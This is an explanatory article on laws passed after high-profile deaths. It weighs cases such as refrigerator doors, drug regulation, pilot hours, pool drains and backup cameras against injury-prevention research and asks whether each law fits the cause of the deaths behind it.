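# How high-profile tragedies shape the quality of technology safety laws

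## What is a tragedy-driven law, and how can its quality be judged?

A tragedy-driven law is a law that its supporters publicly tie to one or a few widely reported deaths or injuries. American legislatures have passed many of them, on subjects from cribs and household appliances to sex offenders, online abuse and social media. Some are named after the person harmed. Megan's Law, which set up registers of sex offenders and a system for notifying their neighbours, is named after Megan Kanka, a seven-year-old murdered by a neighbour who had two earlier convictions for sexual assault. The newest cover AI companions, chatbots that can sustain a human-like relationship with a user over many conversations. California's Adam's Law of September 2026 is one of several that followed the deaths of teenagers.

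Sponsors usually present a tragedy-driven law as a way to prevent similar tragedies. Whether it can do so is largely a factual question. Answering it requires finding out what led to the death and checking whether the law's requirements address those causes.

A victim-named law is a tragedy-driven law that carries the name of a person harmed. Scholars also call these "apostrophe laws", and the term "tombstone law" is used too. In *What's in a Name?*, a study of 47 federal examples, Fanarraga (2020) set two conditions. The person named must have suffered a harm, which can include self-harm, and the law must address that harm and aim to prevent it in future. Without both conditions, the category would include many laws that were not meant to prevent an injury, because Congress often names laws after people. It passes an act for every Congressional Gold Medal and every post office it renames.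 The Hobbs Bridge Act bears its sponsor's name, and the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act honoured a senator who had served in the Navy.

The tragedy behind a law does not have to be a crime. Fanarraga includes the Danny Keysar Child Product Safety Notification Act of 2008, named for a 16-month-old who died when a portable crib collapsed at his childcare facility. The crib had been recalled five years earlier, but nobody at the facility knew. A tragedy-driven law also does not have to be named for a victim. Congress passed the Refrigerator Safety Act of 1956 because small children kept suffocating in refrigerators, but the Act does not mention any of them.

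### The causal chain and Haddon's framework

A causal chain is the sequence of events and conditions that led to a harm, and someone might break it at any link. Causal fit is how well a law's requirement breaks a link in the chain leading to the harm it is meant to prevent. Both ideas draw heavily on the work of William Haddon Jr., a physician who worked in New York State's health department and later ran the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. In *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* (1980), Haddon complained that most earlier work on injuries had been a search for the shortcomings of the people involved.

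Haddon's alternative came from the study of infectious disease, where epidemiologists separate the host (the person who falls ill), the agent (which must be present for the illness to occur) and the environment in which they meet. In malaria, the agent is a parasite, and a mosquito carries it. In most injuries, Haddon argued, the agent is energy, which is mechanical in a fall or a car crash, thermal in a burn and electrical in an electrocution. An object or animal carries the energy to the body, as the mosquito carries the parasite. A few injuries come from the lack of something the body needs. Haddon's example was frostbite, which comes from a lack of heat, and injuries from a lack of oxygen belong in the same group.

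He then divided time into three phases, before, during and after the damaging event, and crossed them with the human, the carrier and the environment. Each cell of the resulting grid, now known as the Haddon matrix, is a place to intervene. For a worker whose hand might get caught in an industrial machine, the entries for the machine include a shield over the moving parts (before), an automatic shutoff (during) and an emergency release that frees the hand (after). Training the worker goes in the human column. Runyan and Baker (2009), in *Understanding energy damage*, observe that the model tends to lead people towards engineering and policy more than towards education.

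A legislature can sometimes write a good law without settling exactly why a person died. Baker and Haddon (1974), in *Reducing Injuries and Their Results*, argued that the importance of a contributing cause should not decide which measure to choose. Drink contributes to a large share of fatal crashes, yet an airbag protects people whether the crash began with a drunk driver, a burst tyre or an icy road. Haddon made a similar point about pasteurisation, which prevents disease even when no one knows which germ was in the milk. This reasoning applies only where many different causal chains share a link, such as the impact of a body against a dashboard; otherwise, lawmakers still need to know the causes.

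Haddon also introduced the distinction between passive and active protection. Passive protection is built into the product and works without the user doing anything. Active protection, such as a warning or a parental control, works only if someone reads, remembers or does something. For example, purifying the public water supply is passive, while telling households to boil their water is active. Baker and Haddon had evidence from cars for preferring passive protection. A professionally made television campaign did not raise seat-belt use, and the reminder buzzers fitted to 1972 models had no substantial effect because most people found ways around them. The 1974 models would not start until the people in front had handled their belts in the right order, yet only about half of drivers wore them, compared with a quarter in cars without this feature.

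### Six tests

The first question about a tragedy-driven law is whether it addresses the cause of the tragedy, but a law can do that and still have little effect. Six tests cover most of the ways such a law can go wrong.

1. Causal fit: does the requirement break a link in the chain, and would it have done so in the actual cases that prompted the law?
2. Coverage: does it reach the people at risk, including those who use an older product, or one that falls just outside the legal definition?
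3. A duty that can be checked: could an inspector or a judge tell whether a company had complied? Precise duties do well here. A duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, is harder to check, but it can reach hazards that no legislator thought of.
4. Survival in court: a law that judges block protects no one. In the United States this bears hardest on laws that touch speech.
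5. Side effects: what does the law cost people who were never in danger, and does it push anyone towards something worse?
6. Measurement: did anyone count the harm before and after, and consider what else might explain a change?

### Children in refrigerators

Refrigerators of the early 1950s commonly had doors that latched automatically and could not be opened from inside. Government scientists conceded at the time that the number of children who died in them each year was small compared with other accidental deaths, and they attributed the public reaction to "the appalling spectacle of even a small number of helpless children suffocating".

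A household dumps or stores an old refrigerator with a working latch. A child climbs in, often during a game of hide-and-seek, and the door latches shut. The child cannot open it from inside. According to the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the tight gasket cuts off the air, and the gasket and insulation keep anyone from hearing the child scream. The child suffocates before anyone looks there.

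Three kinds of measure break this chain in three places.

| Measure | Link it breaks | Who has to act | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning to the public | The child gets to a refrigerator that latches | Every owner and parent | Anyone who misses the warning or forgets it |
| Removal rule | The latch still works after the owner throws the refrigerator out | The owner, once | Refrigerators in use or in storage; owners who ignore the rule |
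| Door that opens from inside | The child cannot get out | The manufacturer, and then the child, who has to push | Every refrigerator built earlier; children too weak to push hard enough |

California tried the removal rule first. According to the epidemiologist Jess Kraus in *Effectiveness of Measures to Prevent Unintentional Deaths of Infants and Children* (1985), the state made it illegal in 1951 to discard a refrigerator where children could get at it, and in 1953 it required owners to remove the door or latch before discarding one. These rules did not cover old refrigerators that people kept. In April 1958, *Children Die In Refrigerators* (1958), in the New Zealand newspaper *Press*, reported that a three-year-old girl in Pasadena had suffocated in an old refrigerator in a shed behind her home. On the same day, searchers in Montreal found two three-year-old boys dead in another.

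A door that opens from inside can protect a trapped child even if the owner forgot to take precautions. By 1955, government and industry had agreed on most of a design standard. The main question left was how hard a frightened two-year-old can push. In a first trial with about 60 nursery children, many of the youngest could not push with ten pounds of force, and a latch that releases at ten pounds is hard to build. A House subcommittee asked for better evidence.

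The work appears in the National Bureau of Standards' *Preliminary Report on a Study of Child Behavior*, dated October 1956. The staff built a playhouse with the inside dimensions of a refrigerator and played a Disney cartoon in it. When a child went in to watch, they shut the door, the cartoon stopped, and the box went dark. An observer watched through an infrared scope and let the child out within three minutes, sooner if the child was very upset. They tested 201 children, nearly all aged two to five, on six devices. One device only measured force and could not open. Of the 170 children with a working release, 83 got out.

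Children's chances of escape depended heavily on the release device. A latch that needed an 18-pound push released 9 of 31 children, while a magnet that needed 12 pounds released 21 of 32. A knob that opened the door when pushed, pulled or turned released 34 of 50. None of the 13 youngest children, those under about two and a half, escaped with either the latch or the magnet. Some children hardly tried to get out. *Research ethics* (Bertram, 2008) quotes the abstract of the version published in 1958, which lists inaction as one of three main types of behaviour. So even this safeguard, which Kraus classes as passive, depends on the child doing something.

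President Eisenhower signed the Act on 2 August 1956, while the tests were still under way. Its text, in the U.S. Code (2010), is a few paragraphs long. Congress banned the sale across state lines of new household refrigerators that would not open from inside, with a penalty of a fine of up to $1,000 or a year in prison. It gave the Secretary of Commerce a year to write the technical standard and manufacturers a further year and 90 days to comply. The standard, still in the Code of Federal Regulations as the *Standard for Devices to Permit the Opening of Household Refrigerator Doors* (2015), took effect on 30 October 1958. It requires that the door open with a force of no more than 15 pounds anywhere along the latch edge, or have a release like a doorknob. Fifteen pounds is between the forces needed to open the two push devices in the tests, and Kraus notes that a significant proportion of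 the children could not have managed it.

Kraus examined California's death certificates from 1960 to 1981 and found 84 children who had suffocated in a refrigerator or freezer. The death rate was high in the early 1960s, dipped, rose again in 1966–68, and then fell significantly. The delay makes sense because refrigerators built in the 1950s lasted about 15 years, and the Act did nothing about those already in kitchens. Kraus was cautious about the cause of the decline, noting that stricter enforcement of the removal rule, closer supervision by parents or a change in how children played might each have contributed.

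Better evidence comes from California, where none of the entrapments from 1972 to 1981 involved a refrigerator made after the Act took effect. Given a 15-year life, many of the refrigerators that households were throwing out by the late 1970s must have been post-1958 models, and an informal survey of one Los Angeles County dump in 1983 found several. If parents had simply become more watchful, some of the remaining deaths should have happened in newer refrigerators. The numbers are small and come from one state, but they suggest that the change in door design helped prevent deaths.

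They also fit the playhouse tests, in which success rose steeply with age. Among children around five, 34 of 48 either got out or, on the device that could not open, pushed hard enough to count as a success, compared with 5 of 35 in the youngest group. In Kraus's data, deaths were most frequent at age five. A standard that failed many two-year-olds in the laboratory was therefore better matched to the children who were dying.

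### Passing one test and failing another

The refrigerator law does very well on causal fit and even better on having a duty that can be checked. An inspector pushes a force gauge against the door at three points near the latch edge. The release has to work after 300,000 openings, after spills, and with the power off. The standard limits side effects by barring any device that would make the refrigerator worse at keeping food. A rule about latches also raises few constitutional questions.

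The law falls short in its coverage. Its definition of a refrigerator is a cabinet that keeps food above freezing, which excludes freezers, and the rule applies only to a refrigerator in its normal operating position, not to one lying on its back in a dump. Kraus counted 31 further deaths in dryers, washers, ice chests and similar containers. California extended its own ban on new sales to freezers in 1970. The larger gap was the stock of old machines. In 1984 the CPSC reported that 96 children had died in refrigerators since 1973, eight of them in 1983. It recommended active protection, which meant taking off the door or chaining it shut.

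Narrowing a duty until an inspector can check it tends to reduce what it covers. A general duty of care on appliance makers might have covered the freezers and dryers from the start, but nobody could have checked compliance with a force gauge. Even a general duty would have missed the old refrigerators, which only their owners could deal with.

A law's measured effects can contradict a judgement based on its design. In 1959 California required a printed warning on thin plastic bags, an active measure with, as far as Kraus could tell, no research behind it. Deaths from the bags fell significantly, but between 1969–71 and 1975–77, which is late for a label on a throwaway product to start working. The federal crib standard of 1973 looked much stronger. It was passive, it rested on an analysis of actual cases, and anyone could check the slat spacing with a ruler. The CPSC reportedly credited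 it with a 40 percent cut in injuries and deaths, but Kraus found no significant fall in crib strangulations in California up to 1981. Older cribs were still in use, and in some newer models that met the slat rule, children had died after catching their heads in a grooved slot.

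## Why does one named death move a legislature when statistics do not?

Congress acted on refrigerator doors in the 1950s even though the officials working on the problem knew that few children died trapped in refrigerators. Much of the evidence from political science and psychology suggests that a single death gets attention that a death rate does not, and that this attention often helps an existing proposal.

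### From a death to a bill

A focusing event is a sudden, widely known harm that puts a problem on the political agenda. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) limits the term to sudden, fairly rare events that do harm or point to worse harm to come. The harm must also fall on an identifiable place or community, and the public and policymakers must learn of the event at about the same time. The timing matters because officials and companies usually know about a slow-building problem long before the public does, and can prepare a defence or keep it quiet. They have no such head start after a plane crash. Car crashes kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, but a few at a time and in different places, so no one learns of them all on the same day.

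Attention can lead to a law only if someone has a proposal. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon described problems, proposals and political conditions as three mostly separate streams. Specialists draft and revise proposals for years, whether or not anyone is listening. A policy window is the short period when an advocate can join a proposal to a problem that politicians want to deal with. For *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?* (2025), Chen and Kappelman interviewed five legislators whose districts had seen mass shootings. One, from California, said that advocates who do not act after a tragedy have "lost an opportunity for public attention to be focused" for long enough to change anything.

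Public alarm can also reinforce itself, a process Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein called an availability cascade in a 1999 law review article. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example, and a vivid death gives everyone the same example. When someone voices alarm, others who know little about the risk take it as evidence of danger, while people with doubts keep quiet because doubting in public looks callous. Each new expression of concern makes the example easier to recall, and the process repeats. Activists and companies sometimes start cascades on purpose. Kuran and Sunstein accepted that cascades can draw attention to hazards that regulators have neglected, but they can also make a very small risk seem large.

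Legislators have particular reason to fear looking callous. The criminologist Kelly Socia observes in *Driving Public Support* (2022) that a victim's name on a bill can deter debate, because it places supporters on the victim's side and makes opponents look soft on crime.

Psychologists offer an explanation based on how individual readers respond. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1968 that people will do much more to save one known person than to prevent a statistical death. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic tested this identifiable victim effect in 2007 by giving people five dollars and asking them to donate some of it to fight hunger in Africa. People who read about one seven-year-old girl gave $2.38 on average, while those who read figures about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. People who read both gave $1.43, so the figures seem to have weakened the story's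 effect.

The evidence for this effect is weaker than its fame suggests. A 2016 meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley found a small average effect, and a 2023 replication of the hunger experiment, with about a thousand people, did not find one. Donating to charity is also very different from voting on legislation, so experiments that use actual bills are more informative.

### The story and the name

*The Power of Victim Narrative* (Reed, Hanzelin, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which people read a bill and voted on it. In the first, 112 university students read a real proposal to restrict solitary confinement in juvenile detention. Half of them also read about Rosemary, a teenager with a history of depression who died by suicide after six weeks in solitary confinement. Every student who read her story voted for the bill, compared with about three quarters of the others,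 according to *The psychological power of naming legislation after victims* (Petrova, 2026).

Part of that gap came from people misreading the bill. Some students who saw only the legal text opposed it because they thought it promoted solitary confinement, a mistake nobody who read the story made. Statutory language is hard to follow, and a story can show what a rule is for. Some of the extra support therefore came from people who would have backed the plain bill if they had understood it, which is a point in favour of the practice.

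In the second experiment, Reed's team recruited 194 adults from a national online panel to read a bill that would make people on parole wear devices to detect alcohol or drugs. Some also read about 16-year-old Amelia Keown, who was killed in Tennessee by a driver on drugs who had recently been released on parole. ScienceBlog's *Victim-Named Laws Win More Votes Whether the Policy Works or Not* reports that 79 percent supported the bill with the story and 62 percent without it. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how much people valued bodily autonomy and whether they already thought the law too harsh. Some people who read only the bill questioned its cost or practicality, but none of those who read about Amelia did.

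Tennessee's legislature passed Amelia's Law unanimously, but a year later no one had enforced it because the departments responsible did not have the devices it required.

The third experiment tested the name and the story separately. Each of 365 undergraduates read the bill with a name, a story, both or neither. The story raised support substantially. The name alone raised it slightly on a graded scale, but the difference was not statistically significant on the main measures. It is less clear why the story works. In the second experiment, sympathy for the victim appeared to explain the story's effect on votes. In the third, the story again increased sympathy, but sympathy did not explain the votes.

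Other researchers have also found that a name by itself has little effect. Sheppard, Moshirnia and Sullivan (2022), in *Do Law Titles Affect Their Favorability and Memorability?*, showed 524 American adults laws with different titles, including acronyms, victims' names and plain descriptions. A victim's name did not make any law more popular. Right-leaning readers rated one conservative law about six out of ten when its title was a victim's name and about nine when it was an acronym.

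A persuasive story does not need to be about one person. *Ripping Yarn* (Gooch, 2018) found that a story about a named individual and a story about a generic group both increased support for changing Social Security, the American pension system. *There's More to the Story* (Skurka, Niederdeppe and Winett, 2020) found a similar result for community-level policies.

If the story matters more than the name, rules about bill titles address the weaker influence. In 2019, South Carolina's state senators barred themselves from naming bills after people or animals, saying they wanted to keep emotion out of policymaking, but a bereaved parent can still testify at a hearing.

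The experiments have limits. The participants were students and online volunteers, and they were voters rather than legislators. The bills were fairly popular even without a story, and no one had to live with the result or pay for it. Reed worries about what critics call crime control theatre, laws that look like a response to a crime but do little to reduce it. According to ScienceBlog, her team suggests that sponsors might have to show before passage that a bill would have prevented the death behind it or would reduce similar harm, which is close to the test of causal fit.

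### Whose deaths become laws

In *Where is Latisha's Law?* (2017), Teresa Kulig and Francis Cullen counted 51 American laws named after crime victims between 1990 and 2016 and found that 86.3 percent honoured White victims. Four honoured Black victims and three honoured Hispanic victims, according to the sociology site The Society Pages, which notes that Black Americans suffer far more violent crime than White Americans. About 65 percent of the laws honoured female victims.

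Fanarraga found a smaller imbalance in her federal list, where 47 of the 63 people named were White and 11 were Black. Slightly more than half were male. All eight federal laws from the 1990s were named after White victims, and the first named after an African American came in 2004.

The public may care more about White victims, a possibility Socia tested in August 2020 by asking 1,000 American adults about a proposed law against using a phone while driving. One version of the proposal mentioned only recent accidents. The other eight described a pedestrian killed by a driver who was checking email, and they varied the victim's race, sex and age, using the names Latisha, Trisha, DeShawn and Shawn. Across those eight versions, a named victim raised the odds of strong support by a factor of about 1.6. Each name came with a story, so this result does not conflict with the finding that names alone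 do little.

Race did not have the expected effect. Only three versions did significantly better than the one without a victim, and their victims were a Black woman, a Black girl and a Black boy. Strong support was 23 percentage points lower when the victim was a White woman than when she was a Black woman. Versions with a child victim did no better than those with an adult. Socia thought that nationwide protests over the killing of Black Americans at the time probably influenced the results. Even so, the experiment does not support the idea that voters reject laws for Black victims.

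The imbalance may therefore arise earlier, and depend on which deaths reporters cover, which families have the time and contacts to campaign, and which cases politicians take up. If so, a hazard that mostly kills people the press overlooks is less likely to lead to a law, however many it kills.

### What a tragedy changes in a legislature

Mass shootings offer better evidence of what legislators do than experiments with readers, because their timing is hard to predict and they strike some states and not others. In *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (2020), Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin used this variation to study 25 years of state legislation. They found that one mass shooting increased the number of gun bills introduced in the state by about 15 percent over the following year, and by more when the shooting received more news coverage. Per death, a mass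 shooting led to dozens of times as many bills as an ordinary gun homicide.

The effect on enacted laws depended on which party controlled the legislature. Under Republican control, the number of laws loosening gun restrictions roughly doubled in the year after a shooting. Under Democratic control, there was no significant change. The shootings gave legislators a reason to act, and the laws that followed tended to be ones the majority already favoured. Poliquin told UCLA Anderson Review that he expected supporters of gun control to be better organised in future and ready with specific policies whenever a shooting made the news.

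Chen and Kappelman asked whether a shooting changes how individual legislators vote. They used a gun-control group's classification of more than 15,000 bills to place 14,585 state legislators on a scale from permissive to restrictive, based on their votes from 2011 to 2022. They then compared changes in voting among legislators who had a mass shooting in their district with changes among those who did not. Across 53 shootings and 90 affected legislators, the average effect was close to zero, and they could rule out an average effect larger than about a fifth of a standard deviation.

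After the Sandy Hook school shooting in 2012, two Republicans who represented the area helped pass Connecticut's strict new gun law despite party pressure. Legislators more often seem to yield to that pressure. A California Republican told researchers that party leaders had put the cost of speaking about gun control at a million dollars per tweet, though the researchers could not confirm this.

The two studies are compatible. A legislature can pass more laws without any member changing position if the majority brings forward more of the bills it already supports, which is how Kingdon's window works. Gun policy is unusually partisan, though. Opposition to laws on cribs or online pharmacies is more likely to come from an industry than a party, and a death may change more votes there.

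### Whose remedy the death carries

Fanarraga considered three explanations for federal victim-named laws. The law might honour the victim. If so, one would expect the family to have campaigned for it and the law to address the harm. It might be a strategy, in which a legislator attaches a well-known victim's name to a bill they already wanted. Or it might be purely symbolic, with little practical effect intended.

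There is some evidence for each. About 71 percent of the victims or their families had campaigned for legislation. The Joshua Omvig Veterans Suicide Prevention Act of 2007 fits the symbolic explanation, since it ordered a prevention programme but authorised no money for it. Fanarraga concluded that the strategic explanation fits most of the laws. Of the 47, 26 (55 percent) had already failed in Congress as the same or a very similar bill without the victim's name, some of them four or five times. Victims' names also took almost five years on average to appear in a bill, though Megan Kanka's unusually appeared after 13 days. Fanarraga took the delay as a sign that legislators look back for a suitable case.

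These figures do not show that a name helps a bill to pass. Fanarraga's list contains only enacted laws, so it leaves out every named bill that failed, and she did not measure how often ordinary bills also fail before they become law. Socia mentions one failure, the Bobbi White Act, named for a teacher who died in a distracted-driving crash. Oklahoma legislators had proposed it in several sessions since 2017 without getting it through the state senate. The delay may also occur because a grieving family needs years before it is ready to campaign.

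A bill written before the death can also be the right one. Fanarraga found three cases in which the bill was older than the death, and they turned out very differently.

- Ryan Haight was 18 when he died of an overdose in 2001, after a doctor he had never met prescribed a painkiller that an internet pharmacy delivered. A member of Congress had introduced a bill to regulate online pharmacies in August 1999. The Ryan Haight Act, which finally passed in 2008, prohibits supplying controlled drugs over the internet without a valid prescription. This is a close fit, and the earlier bill looks like foresight.
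- Laci Peterson was eight months pregnant when her husband murdered her in 2002. Members of Congress had been introducing bills since 1999 to make harm to a foetus a separate offence in certain federal crimes, and in 2004 they passed one as Laci and Conner's Law. California already had a foetal homicide law, and its prosecutors had charged the husband with both deaths. The federal law would have changed nothing in that case.
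- An inmate killed Eric Williams, a federal prison officer, in 2013. About four years earlier, a bill had proposed a pilot programme to try out pepper spray for prison staff. The Eric Williams Act required the prisons to issue the spray without a pilot, so Congress gave up the chance to find out first how well it worked.

Legislators did something similar with AI companions when they revived California's AB 1064, which the governor had vetoed in 2025. It is therefore hard to judge a bill's quality from the fact that it predates the death. Comparing what the bill requires with what caused the harm is more useful.

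### The drug laws of 1938 and 1962

*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin, 2007) discusses the "tragedy narrative" that historians of regulation often tell, in which a dramatic event stirs public opinion and politicians respond by regulating. The usual example is the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which followed the deaths of people who had taken Elixir Sulfanilamide.

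The drug was an early antibacterial, and its manufacturer had dissolved it in diethylene glycol, a poison. The company had not tested the mixture for safety, and the law did not require it to. In the autumn of 1937 the elixir killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the remaining stock only because it was mislabelled, since "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol.

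In 1933, Senator Royal Copeland introduced a bill to replace the 1906 drug law. By 1937 its supporters and opponents had already settled most of their arguments, but Congress had stalled (Ballent, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). *Part II*, the FDA's own history, lists the changes the agency had been asking for, including quality standards for food, powers over cosmetics and medical devices, a ban on false claims about treatments, and clearer rights to inspect factories.

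None of those would have required anyone to test the elixir. That requirement came later. MDDUS's *Drugs that will take little lives*, an article from a British medical defence organisation, describes how an official report on the deaths included a letter and photograph from a bereaved mother, and how legislators redrafted the stalled bill in response. The law, which President Roosevelt signed eight months after the first deaths, created a legal category of "new drug" and required companies to show that such drugs were safe before selling them. A basic toxicity test would very probably have shown that the solvent was poisonous. The tragedy therefore revived an older bill and gave it its most important provision.

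Critics put more weight on how FDA officials used opportunities to expand their influence, as Reason does in *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, its review of Carpenter's later history of the agency. Officials may have done so, but the testing rule still addressed the gap that had let the elixir onto the market.

Individual stories could also work against the regulator. An article from the Milbank Memorial Fund, a health policy foundation, describes an exhibition of letters from diabetics thanking the maker of a remedy called Banbar for saving their lives. Beside the letters were the same patients' death certificates from months later. The 1938 Act gave the FDA power to go to court over false claims, but the agency struggled to use this power because patients' personal accounts were hard to counter.

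The remedy fit the cause less well in 1962. Thalidomide, a sedative, had caused thousands of severe birth defects in Europe, Australia and elsewhere. It never went on general sale in the United States, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better safety data under the 1938 law. But the manufacturer had given samples to more than a thousand American doctors for trials, and a small number of babies in the country were harmed. Senator Estes Kefauver had spent three years investigating the drug industry, mainly over high prices, and his bill was in trouble. When the thalidomide story broke in the summer of 1962, Congress revived the bill and passed it that October, without most of his measures on prices.

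The new law is best known for requiring companies to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe. Thalidomide was an effective sedative, so this requirement would not have kept it off the market. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the requirement had sharply reduced the number of new drugs without enough benefit to make up for it. Other economists attribute part of the decline to trends that had begun earlier or also appeared abroad.

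The effectiveness rule addressed a different problem from the one that got it passed. Defenders of the law can reasonably reply that other provisions did deal with how thalidomide had reached Americans. Researchers now had to obtain patients' consent, the FDA gained more control over trials, and a drug no longer received approval automatically if the agency missed a deadline. Effectiveness also bears on safety, since no one can decide whether a risk is acceptable without knowing what the patient gains. The rule solved a real problem, too. When the FDA later reviewed more than 3,000 products already on sale, it judged about a thousand of them ineffective.

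### The 1,500-hour rule

In February 2009 a Colgan Air flight crashed on its approach to Buffalo, New York, killing all 49 people aboard and one on the ground. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the captain had reacted wrongly to a warning of a stall, in which the wings lose lift. Pilots normally recover by lowering the nose, but he pulled it up. The board also criticised the crew for failing to monitor the aircraft's speed and for chatting during the approach, and the airline for its procedures in icy conditions.

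Victims' families campaigned to change the law, and Congress passed a new one in August 2010. Its best-known provision requires first officers on passenger airlines to hold the same class of licence as captains, which normally takes 1,500 hours of flying. Previously, a first officer could start with about 250. But the Colgan captain had more than 3,000 hours and the first officer more than 2,000, so the rule would not have kept either of them out of the cockpit. When the Federal Aviation Administration wrote the detailed rule in 2013, its analysts could not find a measurable relationship between the 1,500-hour requirement and accidents.

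Other parts of the same Act fit the crash much better. They called for training in recovering from stalls, new limits on pilots' duty hours to reduce fatigue, and a database of pilots' records. The database mattered because the captain had failed several flight tests, and the airline did not know about all of them.

The families and the main pilots' union still defend the hours rule. They argue that experience teaches judgement that a simulator cannot, and that a rule based on the facts of one crash would be too narrow. They also point out that after the Colgan crash, American passenger airlines went almost 16 years without another crash on that scale, until a collision over Washington in January 2025. Regional airlines reply that the rule has made pilots scarce and caused small cities to lose flights, and that hours spent towing banners in a light aircraft teach little about flying an airliner.

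The safety record cannot settle the dispute, because the training, fatigue and hours rules all came within a few years of one another, and fatal accidents had been declining before any of them. An inspector can check compliance with the 1,500-hour rule just by reading a logbook, but neither the crash investigation nor the regulator's analysis gives much reason to credit the rule with the improvement.

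## Did product safety laws passed after deaths remove the cause?

Product safety laws can address the cause of death more easily than a measure like the 1,500-hour rule, because the cause is usually a physical thing that a manufacturer can redesign. Between 2007 and 2022, Congress passed six well-known product safety laws after deaths, and all six address something that contributed to those deaths. There is less evidence that the laws saved lives. Deaths on pool drains fell after the law, and cameras have probably reduced injuries to small children behind reversing cars. Crib deaths and furniture injuries were already falling when Congress acted. Nobody seems to have published a before-and-after count for button batteries or hotel telephones.

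### Pool drains

A pool pump draws water out through drains in the floor or wall. If a swimmer's body covers a drain, the suction can hold an adult under water. Hair can also tangle in a drain cover, and an arm or leg can go into the pipe if the cover is missing. Virginia Graeme Baker, aged seven, died in June 2002 after becoming stuck on a hot tub drain. She had swum unassisted since she was three. Two men had to pull her off the drain, according to Pool Safely, the CPSC's campaign against drowning.

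Congress passed the Virginia Graeme Baker Pool and Spa Safety Act in 2007. According to CPSC guidance, the law has required every public pool and spa to have drain covers that meet an engineering standard since 19 December 2008. A public pool with a single drain that a body could block also needs a backup, such as a device that shuts off the pump when it detects a blockage. New covers for home pools must meet the same standard, but owners do not have to replace old ones.

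The standard, ASME/ANSI A112.19.8, already existed when Congress acted. Under it, laboratories test whether a pool drain cover traps hair or holds a body, and assign the cover a maximum flow rate. CPSC has since adopted a successor, APSP-16.

CPSC staff listed 97 entrapments from 1999 to 2010. Twelve were fatal, and 11 of the dead were children. The cover was broken or missing in seven of the 12 deaths.

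Deaths had been falling before the law. Claims Journal's *As Summer Starts, CPSC Warns of Drowning Dangers* (2005) reported 27 deaths since 1990. Subtracting the eight on the staff's list for 1999 to 2005 leaves about 19 in the previous nine years, or roughly two a year. From 1999 to 2008 there were 12, or 1.2 a year. If the rate had kept falling in the same proportion, about seven people would have died in the next ten years. CPSC reported no deaths from 2009 to 2013, and Zhang's *2014–2018 Reported Circulation/Suction Entrapment Incidents* (2019) listed two from 2014 to 2018. The numbers are small and the agency depends on the reports it receives, but the law probably prevented some deaths.

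The locations of the deaths support this. Five of the 12 earlier deaths happened in public pools or spas, where the law made owners replace their drain covers. Zhang knew of no child who had died on a drain cover in a public pool or spa since the law took effect. Both later deaths were in home spas where the drain cover was missing or had come off. Hair still caught on covers in six of the 11 entrapments from 2014 to 2018, but all six children survived.

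In 2011, CPSC said that some laboratories might have tested pool and spa drain covers improperly (*Government Investigation Raises Concerns About Pool and Spa Drain Cover Testing*). Eight manufacturers then recalled about a million covers with wrong flow ratings (CPSC, *Eight Manufacturers Recall Pool and In-Ground Spa Drain Covers*). No one had reported an injury.

Congress also hoped to reduce ordinary drownings, which at the time killed nearly 300 children under five a year in pools and spas. It relied on public education and on grants to states that required fences and similar barriers. ConsumerAffairs reports that an average of 376 children under 15 drowned in pools and spas each year from 2021 through 2023. Nearly four in five were under five, which is still about 300 a year.

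### Reversing cars

In October 2002, a father on Long Island reversed the family's car over his two-year-old son, Cameron Gulbransen, in their driveway. He had looked, but a child that small standing close behind a large car does not appear in any mirror.

The Cameron Gulbransen Kids Transportation Safety Act, signed in 2008, required the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to expand the area that drivers must be able to see behind their vehicles. Congress left the method open, naming mirrors, sensors and cameras as possibilities. NHTSA tested all three and found that only cameras would significantly reduce reversing crashes (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2011). Extra mirrors did not show enough, and sensors did little better because drivers who heard a warning but saw nothing rarely paused for more than a moment.

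NHTSA's final rule covers vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds. Drivers must be able to see a zone 10 feet wide and 20 feet long directly behind the vehicle. Technicians test this by placing posts about as tall as an 18-month-old child around the zone. The rearview image must appear within two seconds of the driver selecting reverse. All new vehicles have had to comply since May 2018.

HealthDay's *Backup Cameras Save Kids' Lives, Study Says* describes the most quoted evaluation, by researchers at UTHealth Houston. They found that one trauma centre treated 53 children under five who had been hit by reversing cars between January 2011 and the start of the backup camera mandate, and 18 from then until late 2024. The rate fell 62 percent, from about seven a year to fewer than three. Kids and Car Safety's *Backup camera mandate linked to sharp drop in child backover deaths* reports nearly the same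 trend in a separate list of 28 children, which the advocacy group compiled itself.

The drop is too large for the mandate to explain alone. The rule applies only to new vehicles, and most cars on American roads between 2018 and 2024 were older. Cameras had also been spreading for years. Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine, describes company buyers asking for them before the deadline, and NHTSA decided to add them to its ratings of new cars before it finished the rule. One hospital's caseload can also change for other reasons.

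Studies that compare cars with and without cameras avoid much of this problem. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, found that cameras cut backing crashes by 36 percent among drivers aged 70 and over and by 16 percent among younger drivers, according to Jalopnik's *Do Backup Cameras Make Driving Safer?*. Those figures include crashes that only dented a bumper. A peer-reviewed 2017 study of Australian and New Zealand crashes by Michael Keall and colleagues counted only injured pedestrians and found about 40 percent fewer cases among cars with cameras. Cameras therefore reduce these crashes but do not prevent most of them. They are only partly a passive protection, because the driver has to look at the screen and brake.

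### Cribs

Danny Keysar died in 1998 because the hinged top rails of a portable crib folded inward and closed on his neck. No one had tested the design for this failure before it went on sale, and a recall issued before his death never reached the people using the crib.

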